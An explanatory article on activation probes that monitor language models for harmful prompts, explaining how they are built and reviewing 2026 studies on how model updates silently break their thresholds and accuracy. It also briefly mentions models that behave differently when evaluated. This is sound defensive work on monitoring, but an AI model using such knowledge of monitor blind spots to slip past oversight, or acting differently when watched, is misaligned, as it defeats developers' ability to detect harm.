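# Keeping safety components valid when the AI model they depend on is updated

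## Safety components that read a model's internal activations

Developers of AI language models run safety components alongside them, such as software that flags requests for help with a weapon or leaks of personal data. Many of these components are classifiers that take in text. Others take in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while turning a user's words into a response, and a developer has to fit such a component to a particular model. Developers later compress the model to make it cheaper to run, train it further, or replace it with a new version, often on a schedule unrelated to the safety component. The component keeps running after the change, but it may no longer work, and its output may not reveal the problem.

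### Activations

A language model is a stack of layers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer revises the vectors, mixing in information from other tokens, and the model uses the last layer's vectors to predict the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them for lay readers as long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out.

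Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with some 70 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has 80 layers, and its activation vectors hold 8,192 numbers per token. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces about 819,000 numbers at a single layer. These numbers are useful for safety because some properties of a text leave a simple trace in them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes this structure as often approximately linear for certain concepts, meaning that prompts with the property tend to lie further along some direction in the 8,192-dimensional space than prompts without it. A very small classifier can find that direction.

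### How a developer makes a probe

That small classifier is called a probe. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) explain in full how to build one that detects harmful prompts. Their method is typical enough to serve as a step-by-step example.

The developer starts with labelled examples, in this case 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, runs them through the underlying model (the language model that the probe is to monitor) and records the activations. The developer then chooses which layer to use. Shire and Kim tried every second layer and kept the one whose probes best separated harmful from harmless prompts that had not been used for fitting. McKenzie and colleagues used a similar procedure to choose layer 31 of Llama's 80. The developer also chooses which token positions to use, because a prompt yields one vector per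 token and the simplest probe takes one vector per prompt. Shire and Kim average over tokens. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses the final token of the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining tokens and got their best results on development data from an "attention" probe, which learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts.

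The developer then standardises the features. For each of the vector's coordinates, this means subtracting the average over the training prompts and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a coordinate with naturally large values does not swamp the rest. Call the standardised vector x. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds a list of weights w, one per coordinate, and a single offset b such that the score

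w·x + b

comes out high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The dot stands for multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding up the results.

In the last step, the component compares the score with a threshold T and flags any prompt that scores T or higher. Shire and Kim set T using a separate batch of harmless prompts, choosing the lowest observed score that at most 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts in the batch, T is near the tenth-highest score. T therefore depends on the few unusual harmless prompts that the probe scores as most like harmful ones, and hardly at all on the other 990.

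The finished component consists of a layer number, a rule for combining tokens, the averages and standard deviations, w, b and T. For a model of Llama's size, that is roughly 25,000 numbers. All of them come from the version of the underlying model used for fitting. The weight on coordinate 4,017, for example, is useful only as long as that coordinate carries the same information as it did in that version.

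### Measuring whether a probe works

At a given threshold, a probe's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its detection rate (also called "true-positive rate" or "recall") is the share of harmful inputs it flags. The probe's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

Suppose ten harmless prompts score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 11, five harmful prompts score 9, 10, 12, 13 and 14, and the threshold T is 10. One of the ten harmless prompts reaches the threshold, so the false-positive rate is 10%. Four of the five harmful prompts reach it, so the detection rate is 80%. Raising T to 12 would remove the false alarm but cut the detection rate to 60%. The false-positive rate is especially important to a developer who expects a lot of harmless traffic, because even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million harmless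 requests a day.

Researchers also commonly measure a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. According to Google's teaching page *Classification*, the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the harmful prompt scores higher in 48 of the 50 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt. The exceptions are the two pairs in which the harmless prompt scores 11 and the harmful one scores 9 or 10. AUROC is therefore 0.96.

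Suppose an update to the model raises every score by 3 while T stays at 10. AUROC stays at 0.96 because every pair keeps its order, but three in ten harmless prompts now reach the threshold instead of one in ten. If the update instead lowers every score by 3, AUROC is still 0.96 and the false alarms disappear, but detection drops from 80% to 40%. Shire and Kim conclude that because AUROC doesn't involve a threshold, a check based on it cannot establish that the operating point still holds. Much of the evidence on updates is reported as AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank prompts.

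### Why developers use probes

Probes are attractive mainly because they require less computation than the obvious alternative, a second language model that processes the same conversation and judges it. A probe reuses computation that the underlying model has already done to answer the user, whereas a second model has to do all its own.

McKenzie and colleagues made the comparison for "high-stakes" interactions, meaning conversations whose content suggests that significant harm could follow. They estimated the arithmetic operations that each monitor needs per token:

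| Monitor | Operations per token | Multiple of the probe's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 16,384 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 billion | about 120,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | about 1 million |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55 billion | about 3.3 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B as a separate monitor | 140 billion | about 8.5 million |

This is how the paper arrives at its headline compute saving of six orders of magnitude. The estimate leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations, which is fair if the underlying model is processing the conversation anyway. It also leaves out the training of both the probes and the language-model monitors. Omitting training matters more for a probe that has to be checked, and perhaps refitted, each time the underlying model changes than for a component that a developer fits once.

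The probe's average AUROC across the test datasets was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language-model monitors. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a monitor that needs more computation. A false alarm from the probe then uses some extra computation but does not block a user.

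Other estimates also show that probes need far less computation than separate guard models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 takes about 377 thousand operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-weight model. (With the larger dimensions that McKenzie and colleagues list for Gemma 3, the first figure would be nearer 670 thousand, still far below 8 billion.) Probes also save time, because they can run while the underlying model is generating, whereas a guard model adds to the response time. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports under 1 millisecond for its probes, which are larger than linear ones, against 50 to 500 milliseconds for typical generation. A probe can also stop a harmful answer partway through.

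These savings have led developers to use probes outside research. Anthropic's system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a probe, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work to add probes to production deployments of Gemini.

### Other components with the same dependence

Probes are the best-studied case, but several other designs also take activations as their input or act on them directly.

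- **Classifiers on embeddings.** An embedding is a single vector that stands for a whole text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, study toxicity classifiers of this sort, which take the model's vector for the last token, scale it to unit length and apply logistic regression. The difference from a probe is mostly one of name.
- **Retrained final layers.** Here the developer copies the last layer or layers of the model and trains the copy to classify, while the earlier layers do double duty. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use an illustrative overhead of 4.25% of the main model's computation for one retrained layer and 0.1% for a simple probe. The retrained layer still expects the activations that the old earlier layers produced.
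- **Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Some researchers build classifiers on those features, and the dictionary itself is fitted to one model's activations.
- **Steering directions.** A steering direction is a vector that a developer adds to or subtracts from the activations to change the model's behaviour. It can be as simple as the difference in activations between one pair of prompts, the method that *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* credits in work on models that behave differently under evaluation. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes a use in safety testing: when researchers subtracted an "eval-awareness" vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model's measured misalignment rose from 0% to 8%. If such a vector no longer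 points the right way, the test result may be wrong even though no classifier is involved.

Guards that take in only text do not depend on the model's internal activations. Llama Guard, for example, is a fine-tuned language model that classifies prompts and responses. An update may change what the underlying model writes, and so change the mix of text that the guard receives, but that text is still English. Duan notes that text-level guards are easier to reuse across models, which makes them an alternative where updates are frequent, but that they have no access to the model's internal state before it produces output.

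### What an update changes

The word "update" covers very different operations, including some that preserve the model's behaviour as closely as possible and some that are meant to change it.

| Update | What it alters | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | The precision of the weights, typically from 16 bits to 8 or 4; some methods round the activations too | The architecture and, as far as possible, the output for a given input |
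| LoRA adapter | The model's computation, through small trained matrices that run beside the original weights | The original weights |
| Merged adapter | The weights themselves, by adding the same matrices into them | The adapter's effect, apart from rounding |
| QLoRA | Both precision and computation: an adapter on a quantised model | The architecture |
| Further post-training | The weights, through worked examples, preference data or reinforcement learning | Usually the architecture |
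| New release | The weights, and sometimes the model's settings, tokeniser or vector length | Nothing that a developer can take for granted |
| Changed chat template | The standard text and markers around a user's message | The weights |

The last two rows are easy to underestimate. Of the 18 numbered pairs of model versions in Shire and Kim's study, seven differed in configuration as well as weights. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, the developer changed how the model encodes each token's position and removed a limit on how far back its attention reached. Version 0.3 then enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 32,768. The move from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct added a default block of system text, so the new model received extra text along with the same user message. Such a template change can alter the activations even when every weight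 stays the same.

An old probe fails visibly when an update changes the length of the activation vector. Gemma 3's vectors differ in length from Gemma 2's, so a probe's weights for Gemma 2 cannot be multiplied with Gemma 3's activations. Shire and Kim had to exclude the pair for that reason. The other updates in their study keep the length the same, so the old probe runs on the new vectors, computes w·x + b and returns an ordinary-looking number.

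Whether that number is still meaningful depends on the assumption that, for the same input text, the vector from version t of the model approximately equals the vector from version t + 1. Sahoo and colleagues state this assumption formally, and Duan calls it an "implicit contract", but developers seldom write it down. Quantisation aims to preserve the model's outputs and may also preserve its activations. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, and unless someone adds a term for the purpose, it does not penalise changes in the coordinates on which a probe depends. The resulting drift might be too small to matter, might preserve the ranking of prompts but invalidate the threshold, or might disrupt both.

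## What theory and simulation predict when the activations move

Which of these happens depends on the direction of the drift as well as its size. Let x be the standardised activation vector for a prompt before an update, and x + δ the vector for the same prompt afterwards. The frozen probe used to compute w·x + b. It now computes

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

so the update changes the score by w·δ. If δ is perpendicular to w, that product is zero and the score stays where it was, however far the vector has moved. A much shorter δ that points along w can carry the prompt across the threshold.

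Standardisation can magnify drift, because the frozen component still divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the old model. If a coordinate had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across prompts and an update shifts it by 0.02, its standardised value shifts by about 2. A little drift can therefore do the most damage in coordinates that were nearly constant in the old model.

Whether AUROC survives depends on how δ varies between prompts. The four cases below are idealised, and a real update mixes them.

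### A worked example with normal scores

Suppose prompt scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts and about 75% of harmful ones.

AUROC has a simple formula here. Take the score of a random harmful prompt and subtract the score of a random harmless one. The difference is also normal, with mean 3 and standard deviation √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

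AUROC = Φ(gap between the means / √(sum of the two variances)) = Φ(3 / 1.41) ≈ 0.98

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

### A shift common to all inputs

If δ is the same vector d for every prompt, every score moves by the same amount, c = w·d. As with the ten harmless and five harmful prompts scored earlier, AUROC stays the same and only the operating point moves. A shift of +1 raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 9% and detection from 75% to 95%. A shift of −1 lowers the false-positive rate to about 0.04% and detection to 37%. Somebody would probably notice the extra alarms after the upward shift, but the drop in alarms after the downward shift could equally mean that users have stopped sending harmful requests.

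A threshold set for a lower false-positive rate is more sensitive to shifts, because the tail of a normal distribution is steep. In this example, a shift of +0.27 doubles a 1% false-positive rate, while doubling a 5% rate takes a shift of +0.36.

The size of c depends on the angle between d and w. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost perpendicular. Shire and Kim give an average absolute cosine of about 0.012 for 4,096 dimensions, so a shift in a random direction moves the score about 1% as far as an equally long shift along w. If an update's direction is unrelated to harmfulness, the common shift would have to be very large to disturb a harmfulness probe by itself. This may not hold for fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, because the direction of that update could be related to w.

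All this depends on the shift being the same for harmful and harmless prompts. If an update moves harmful prompts by −1 and does not move harmless ones, the gap between them shrinks from 3 to 2 and AUROC falls to 0.92.

### A change of spread

An update can also stretch or compress the activations, so that every score moves away from some central value m, or towards it, by the same factor k:

new score = m + k × (old score − m)

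For any positive k, the scores keep their order, so AUROC does not change, but the operating point can change drastically. With m = 0 and k = 0.5, for example, the harmful scores have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Only 5% of them reach the threshold of 2.33, down from 75%, while AUROC stays at 0.98.

AUROC falls, however, if the scores spread out within each class while the class means stay the same, because the two distributions then overlap more. With the means still at 0 and 3 and both standard deviations at 1.5, AUROC is 0.92.

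Shire and Kim found that a simple model in which an update both shifts and stretches harmless scores fits real updates better than a model with only a shift.

### A rotation

If the update applies the same rotation R to every activation vector x, the frozen probe computes w·(Rx) + b. This equals (Rᵀw)·x + b, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The probe therefore gives the same scores that a probe with the wrong direction, Rᵀw instead of w, would have given on the old model.

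The loss is easy to calculate if the harmless and harmful prompts form two round clouds of equal size and w points from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Rotating the clouds by an angle θ doesn't change their spread along w, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction, but it multiplies the gap between their centres, measured along w, by cos θ. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses this rule as a reference point. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of the gap, which in the worked example lowers AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.97. A rotation of 60° leaves half the gap and an AUROC of 0.86, and at 90° the probe does no better than chance.

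The rule is only a guide because real clouds are not round. Part of a real rotation may also lie in directions perpendicular to w, where it has no effect on the score. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° in real models with little change in AUROC. Detection can still fall at a strict threshold. In the example, a 30° rotation cuts detection from 75% to 61% if the harmless cloud stays centred on 0. Activations usually sit some way from the origin, so a rotation about the origin also shifts both clouds together.

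A new threshold can undo a shift common to all scores. In the example, raising it to 3.33 after a shift of +1 restores both the 1% and the 75%. But changing the threshold cannot widen a gap that has shrunk. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), a study of what similarity measures reveal about quantised models, reports the same contrast in simulated scores. According to Shire and Kim's summary, refitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift but less than half of that lost when the signal weakened.

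### Independent noise on each input

In the last case, δ is a new random vector for each prompt. If each coordinate of δ has standard deviation τ, then w·δ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |w|τ, where |w| is the length of w. The noise doesn't change the class means, but it adds |w|²τ² to the variance of both classes. AUROC falls, and no choice of threshold can restore the old ranking. The false-positive rate rises because more harmless prompts score above the threshold, and detection moves towards 50%.

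However, AUROC declines gradually. Noise as large as the original spread of scores lowers it from 0.98 to 0.93, and noise three times as large lowers it to 0.75.

| Change to the worked example | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Common shift of +1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Common shift of −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| All scores stretched by 1.5 about 0 | 6% | 93% | 0.98 |
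| All scores halved | Nearly 0 | 5% | 0.98 |
| Rotation of 30° about the harmless mean | 1% | 61% | 0.97 |
| Rotation of 60° about the harmless mean | 1% | 20% | 0.86 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | 5% | 68% | 0.93 |
| Noise with standard deviation 3 | 23% | 58% | 0.75 |

### A simulation that reports sudden collapse

Based on the algebra, a linear classifier's ranking should survive many kinds of drift and decline slowly under the rest. In March 2026, however, Sahoo and colleagues reported that perturbations as small as 2% of an embedding's length reduce a toxicity classifier to chance performance.

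They used Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million reader comments from news sites, each with a toxicity score from crowdworkers. They counted a comment as toxic if its score was at least 0.5 and drew a balanced sample of 10,000, using 7,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The embeddings had 896 or 1,024 coordinates and came from two Qwen models, a base model with 0.6 billion weights and an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion. On undisturbed embeddings, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.90.

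Sahoo and colleagues artificially disturbed the test embeddings by an amount σ, rescaled them to length 1 and passed them to the frozen classifier, without updating any model. AUROC fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01, but was close to chance when σ was above 0.02. It was 0.4975 at σ = 0.028 and stayed between about 0.50 and 0.52 as σ rose to 0.10.

Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. It was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors. Sahoo and colleagues call these confident errors silent failures. They conclude that developers must retrain safety classifiers with every model update and keep labelled test sets to check them.

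### The drift was much larger than one degree

Sahoo and colleagues equate σ = 0.02 with an angle of about 1°. For the Gaussian version of their drift, this is wrong by a factor of about 30. Their formula adds noise with standard deviation 0.02 to every coordinate separately. Over 896 coordinates these small disturbances add up to a vector of length

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

against an embedding of length 1. In a space of this size random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is the one whose tangent is 0.6, about 31°. The disturbance is 60% of the embedding's length, and the level that did little damage, σ = 0.01, already corresponds to about 17°.

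The study also used two other kinds of drift, and σ means something different in each. "Directional" drift adds one fixed vector of length σ to every embedding. "Subspace" drift mixes each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself. From the equations in the paper's appendix one can work out the approximate angles for 896 coordinates:

| Simulated drift | What it adds | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 |
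|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Fresh noise for each comment | 31° | 77° |
| Directional | The same vector for all comments | 1° | 9° |
| Subspace | A rotated copy, using the same rotation for all comments | 2° | 14° |

Despite these differences, all three kinds ended with an AUROC of about 0.46 to 0.52 at the largest σ. Sahoo and colleagues take this agreement as a sign of fundamental fragility, but it is hard to reconcile with the geometry.

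The directional result is the most puzzling. Adding the same vector to every embedding shifts every linear score equally, so the ranking stays the same. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterward affects comments slightly differently, but the scaling factor typically varies between comments by less than 0.1% at σ = 0.02 and by about 0.5% at σ = 0.15, so AUROC should hardly change. A collapse in accuracy would make sense, since a large enough shift would put every comment on the same side of the decision boundary and leave accuracy at 50% on a balanced test set, with high confidence throughout. But the printed equations do not explain a collapse in AUROC, so the study's code may do something that they leave out.

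Under the round-cloud rule, subspace drift removes about 3% of the gap even at σ = 0.15. Real embeddings could lose more, by an amount that depends on the data, because a rotation can move large variations into coordinates that used to be nearly constant, and standardisation would then magnify them.

Gaussian drift should lower AUROC gradually, because doubling σ only doubles the noise it adds to the scores. If drift at σ = 0.01 lowers a classifier's AUROC by 5%, from 0.88 to about 0.84, the normal model from the worked example predicts about 0.76 at σ = 0.02 and about 0.71 at σ = 0.028. Sahoo and colleagues instead report chance-level performance, an AUROC of 0.5.

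They explain the cliff with a signal-to-noise ratio. They assume that a typical score has size 1 and that w has length √896, which gives a ratio of 2.79 at σ = 0.02, and they state that classification degrades to chance below a ratio of about 3. But a ratio of 2.79 means that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, which would push a score of 1 below zero only about 5% of the time, far from chance. The calculation also omits the standardisation that the classifier used. The coordinates of a unit vector with 896 entries are about 0.033 in size, and they vary by less than that if the embeddings share a common component, so noise of 0.02 could exceed the natural variation in many of them. This would make a large loss under Gaussian drift plausible, though it would not make the loss sudden.

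### Real updates do not add independent noise

Even a correct simulation of independent noise would have limited relevance to model updates, because an updated model applies the same changed weights to every input. If two comments differ by one word, their activations will usually move in similar ways. Independent noise moves them in unrelated directions, so it destroys relationships between inputs that a real update could preserve.

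Sahoo and colleagues offer Gaussian drift as a model of training noise or quantisation error, but when Duan quantised two real models, the median loss of AUROC was below 0.01. Tsatsos also reports no collapse in AUROC after distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), even though the activations for a prompt moved a long way, with before-and-after cosines that correspond to angles of about 16° to 38°.

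Experiments on search models also suggest that the size of a drift is a poor guide to the harm it does. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, altered E5, a model that turns texts into embeddings for search, and counted how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. Adding random noise to the weights preserved 57% of neighbours, and fine-tuning E5 to match queries with passages preserved 60%. But the noise lowered E5's score on NFCorpus, a search benchmark, by 6.6 points, while the fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.4. Fine-tuning E5 on the same passages to fill in missing words preserved 43% of neighbours and lowered the score by 12.7 points. These experiments measured search quality, not the performance of safety probes, but they measured drift and harm separately, whereas the simulation treats them as one quantity.

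Sahoo and colleagues concede part of this in their appendix, where they write that adding drift before rescaling "may not reflect real model update drift mechanisms". The first open question at the end of the paper is how large drift is in production updates. But in the main text they describe the simulated drift as realistic and suggest that the failure threshold probably understates the danger in practice. Without measurements of real drift, they have no basis for that second claim.

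### Alignment, confidence and retraining

The study also concludes that alignment training makes classifiers worse. The instruction-tuned model's embeddings separated toxic from harmless comments less cleanly, with 18.7% of them closer to the centre of the wrong class, against 12.3% for the base model. At maximum drift, classifiers made 42.1% of their errors with high confidence on the instruction-tuned model and 35.2% on the base model. But one model has almost seven times as many weights as the other, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of tuning and size. Tsatsos made a fairer comparison by testing four base models against their own tuned versions, using harmful requests instead of toxic comments. Probes trained on the tuned versions scored slightly higher in all four cases.

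Sahoo and colleagues' claim about confidence is better supported. Logistic regression turns a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 3 means a 95% probability that a comment is toxic, and a score of −3 means a 95% probability that it is not. If drift moves a toxic comment's score from 3 to −3, the classifier is now wrong but just as confident as before. This follows from the formula and doesn't depend on how realistic the simulated drift is.

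Average confidence can still serve as a warning. In the simulation it fell by 12 percentage points. With 2,000 test comments, the sampling error of the average is at most about 0.6 points, so comparing the average on the same comments before and after the update would have revealed a change. A developer who only checked that confidence still looked reasonably high would have missed it. If the activations shifted together away from the decision boundary, average confidence could increase while the false-positive rate rose sharply, so a steady or rising average does not prove that the component still works.

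The theory does not support the demand for retraining at every update. After a common shift or a uniform stretch, the old w ranks prompts as well as before, and the developer needs only a new threshold. After a rotation, the developer may need a new w or a way to rotate the activations back. If the drift is perpendicular to w, nothing needs fixing. Developers cannot work out from the algebra which of these changes a particular update has caused, so they still have reason to measure the component again after every update.

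## Experiments on whether a frozen probe still tells harmful from harmless

Two studies from 2026 tested probes fitted to one model, unchanged, on updated versions of that model and compared AUROC before and after. In June, Duan found that fine-tuning often makes a frozen probe much worse at its task. In October, Tsatsos found almost no loss, even after the extensive training that turns a base model (one trained only to predict text) into a chat or reasoning model.

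### Twelve updates of two models

Duan trained probes for four properties on two instruction-tuned open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness probes separate harmful from harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, a public moderation dataset. The privacy probes separate text that contains personal data from text that does not. The "refusal-compliance" probes use XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests (killing a Python process) share alarming words with unsafe ones (killing a person). The high-stakes probes use synthetic prompts written from matched templates. Each property had up to 1,000 examples, 70% of them for training.

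The twelve updates were five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter for safety behaviour. Duan trained the LoRA adapters for general instruction following, safety behaviour, and rewriting text to remove personal data. At each of six layers, Duan fitted five probes, each on a different random 85% of the training examples.

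Two models, four properties, twelve updates, six layers and five probes give 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Three of the quantisation methods had no public Gemma version, which left 2,520. Before the full run, Duan fixed three criteria:

- A cell counts only if the probe's AUROC on the original model is at least 0.75.
- A "big drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.
- An "operational failure" is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, wherever it started.

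| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning holds for any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, fewer than 7% of quantisation cells count as big drops, compared with more than 35% for each kind of adapter. Duan's explanation is that only quantisation is designed to preserve the model's outputs.

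Merged and unmerged adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells. Merging changes only how the developer serves the adapter, so the damage must come from what the adapter learned.

Duan attributes the extra damage from QLoRA to adapting a model that is already quantised. But the LoRA figure averages three adapters with different purposes, while the QLoRA figure comes from a safety adapter alone. The gap between 43% and 54% may therefore be due as much to the adapter's purpose as to quantisation.

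The 1,680 fine-tuning cells are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from four kinds of adapter on two models, and probes for the same property on the same updated model are likely to fail together. Duan's 95% confidence interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats the cells as independent, so it is too narrow as a guide to other models. Duan did check that the safety adapter's results were not due to one unlucky training run. The median change in AUROC differed by at most 0.024 across three separately trained versions.

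### Privacy probes failed most often

The results varied more between properties than between kinds of adapter. Duan's headline rates for each property include the quantisation cells, which make up a third of all cells but contain only 16 of the 768 big drops. Leaving them out gives the rates for fine-tuning alone. Some of these are ranges because Duan does not report how many of the 16 drops belong to each property.

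| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change, all updates | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Operational failures, all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% | 4% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% | 0% |

The difference in operational failures is partly due to the probes' starting scores. A typical privacy probe's score has to drop by only 0.15 to fall below 0.70, while a typical refusal-compliance probe's score has to drop by 0.29.

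The order also changes at a strict false-positive rate. At 1%, Duan found a median loss in detection of 11.7 percentage points for high-stakes probes and 6.7 for privacy probes, although the privacy probes had lost far more AUROC. A small fall in AUROC can therefore accompany a sizeable fall in detection, but these figures are rough because only one or two of the roughly 150 harmless examples in a test set score above the threshold at that rate.

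Duan suggests two reasons why privacy probes are fragile. First, the presence of a phone number or an address is a fine-grained feature, which the model may represent along directions in which activations vary little, so that a modest drift overwhelms it. Second, some of the adapters directly retrained how the model handles personal data. The second reason cannot be the main one, because in a smaller grid of three fine-tuning updates, privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under every update, whether or not it concerned privacy. The safety adapter also left the refusal-compliance probes comparatively stable, so retraining a behaviour does not always disturb its probe.

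*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) also found privacy probes fragile, but these probes detect requests for information that the person asking should not have. In the paper's main scenario, a model holds a patient's records and talks to an insurance agent, who is allowed to ask about the latest hospital visit but not about other medical history. Das and Fioretto trained probes on the base model Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to its instruction-tuned version. Accuracy fell at most layers, though it stayed high at several later ones. They advise retraining the probes after fine-tuning, since they take so little compute to train. Accuracy depends on a threshold, so some of the drop may come from the scores shifting together rather than from the probes ranking requests less well.

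### Moved or erased

A frozen probe's AUROC could fall because the update removed the information from the activations, or because the information is still there in a different direction. Duan separated these cases by fitting new probes to the updated model's activations in 42 cells and calculating what share of the loss they recovered:

recovery = (refit AUROC − frozen AUROC) / (original AUROC − frozen AUROC)

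For example, if an update lowers a probe's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 and a refit reaches 0.898, the recovery is 98%. The median recovery in Duan's 42 cells was 98.1%. A new linear probe could not have recovered this much if the update had erased the information, so the old weights w must have been pointing in the wrong direction. The median does not rule out that the signal weakened in some cells.

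Other work on newly trained probes supports the same interpretation. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models from each stage of training, so researchers can compare a model before and after each stage. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes newly trained to detect whether a statement is true make fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, however many labelled examples they use. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the accuracy of probes for information a model must track within its context rose from 0.787 to 0.953 on OLMo-2-7B after supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples). Post-training seems to make some properties easier to detect, but only for a probe fitted to the new activations.

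### Base models and their successors

Tsatsos tested larger changes, using four base models with two successors each. One successor was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by training the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. The other was the original developer's instruction-tuned version.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest and divided it into eight groups, each containing safe and unsafe prompts built on the same alarming words. A probe trained on seven groups was then tested on the eighth, so it could not succeed by learning that group's vocabulary. The angle in the table is between the old and new models' "safety directions". A model's safety direction runs from its average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones.

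| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Change after distillation | Angle | Change after instruction tuning | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

None of the eight changes comes near Duan's cutoff for a big drop. On a second set of prompts, from the benchmark OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest results do not rule out a loss. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the eight test rounds share most of their training data.

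### Why the angle did not predict the loss

The angle includes movement perpendicular to w, which does not affect the score. Tsatsos compared the separation between safe and unsafe scores under the old probe with the separation under a probe trained on the successor. For the distilled models, the round-cloud rule predicts that the old probe keeps 82% to 86% of the new probe's separation, but it kept 88% to 98%. For the instruction-tuned models, it kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

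The updated models were also easier to classify, which offset some of the damage to the old probes. The old probe for Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.899 on the base model and 0.926 on the instruction-tuned version, but a probe trained on the instruction-tuned version reached 0.951. A developer who compared only the first two figures would conclude that the update had done no harm, even though the old probe performed worse than a newly trained one.

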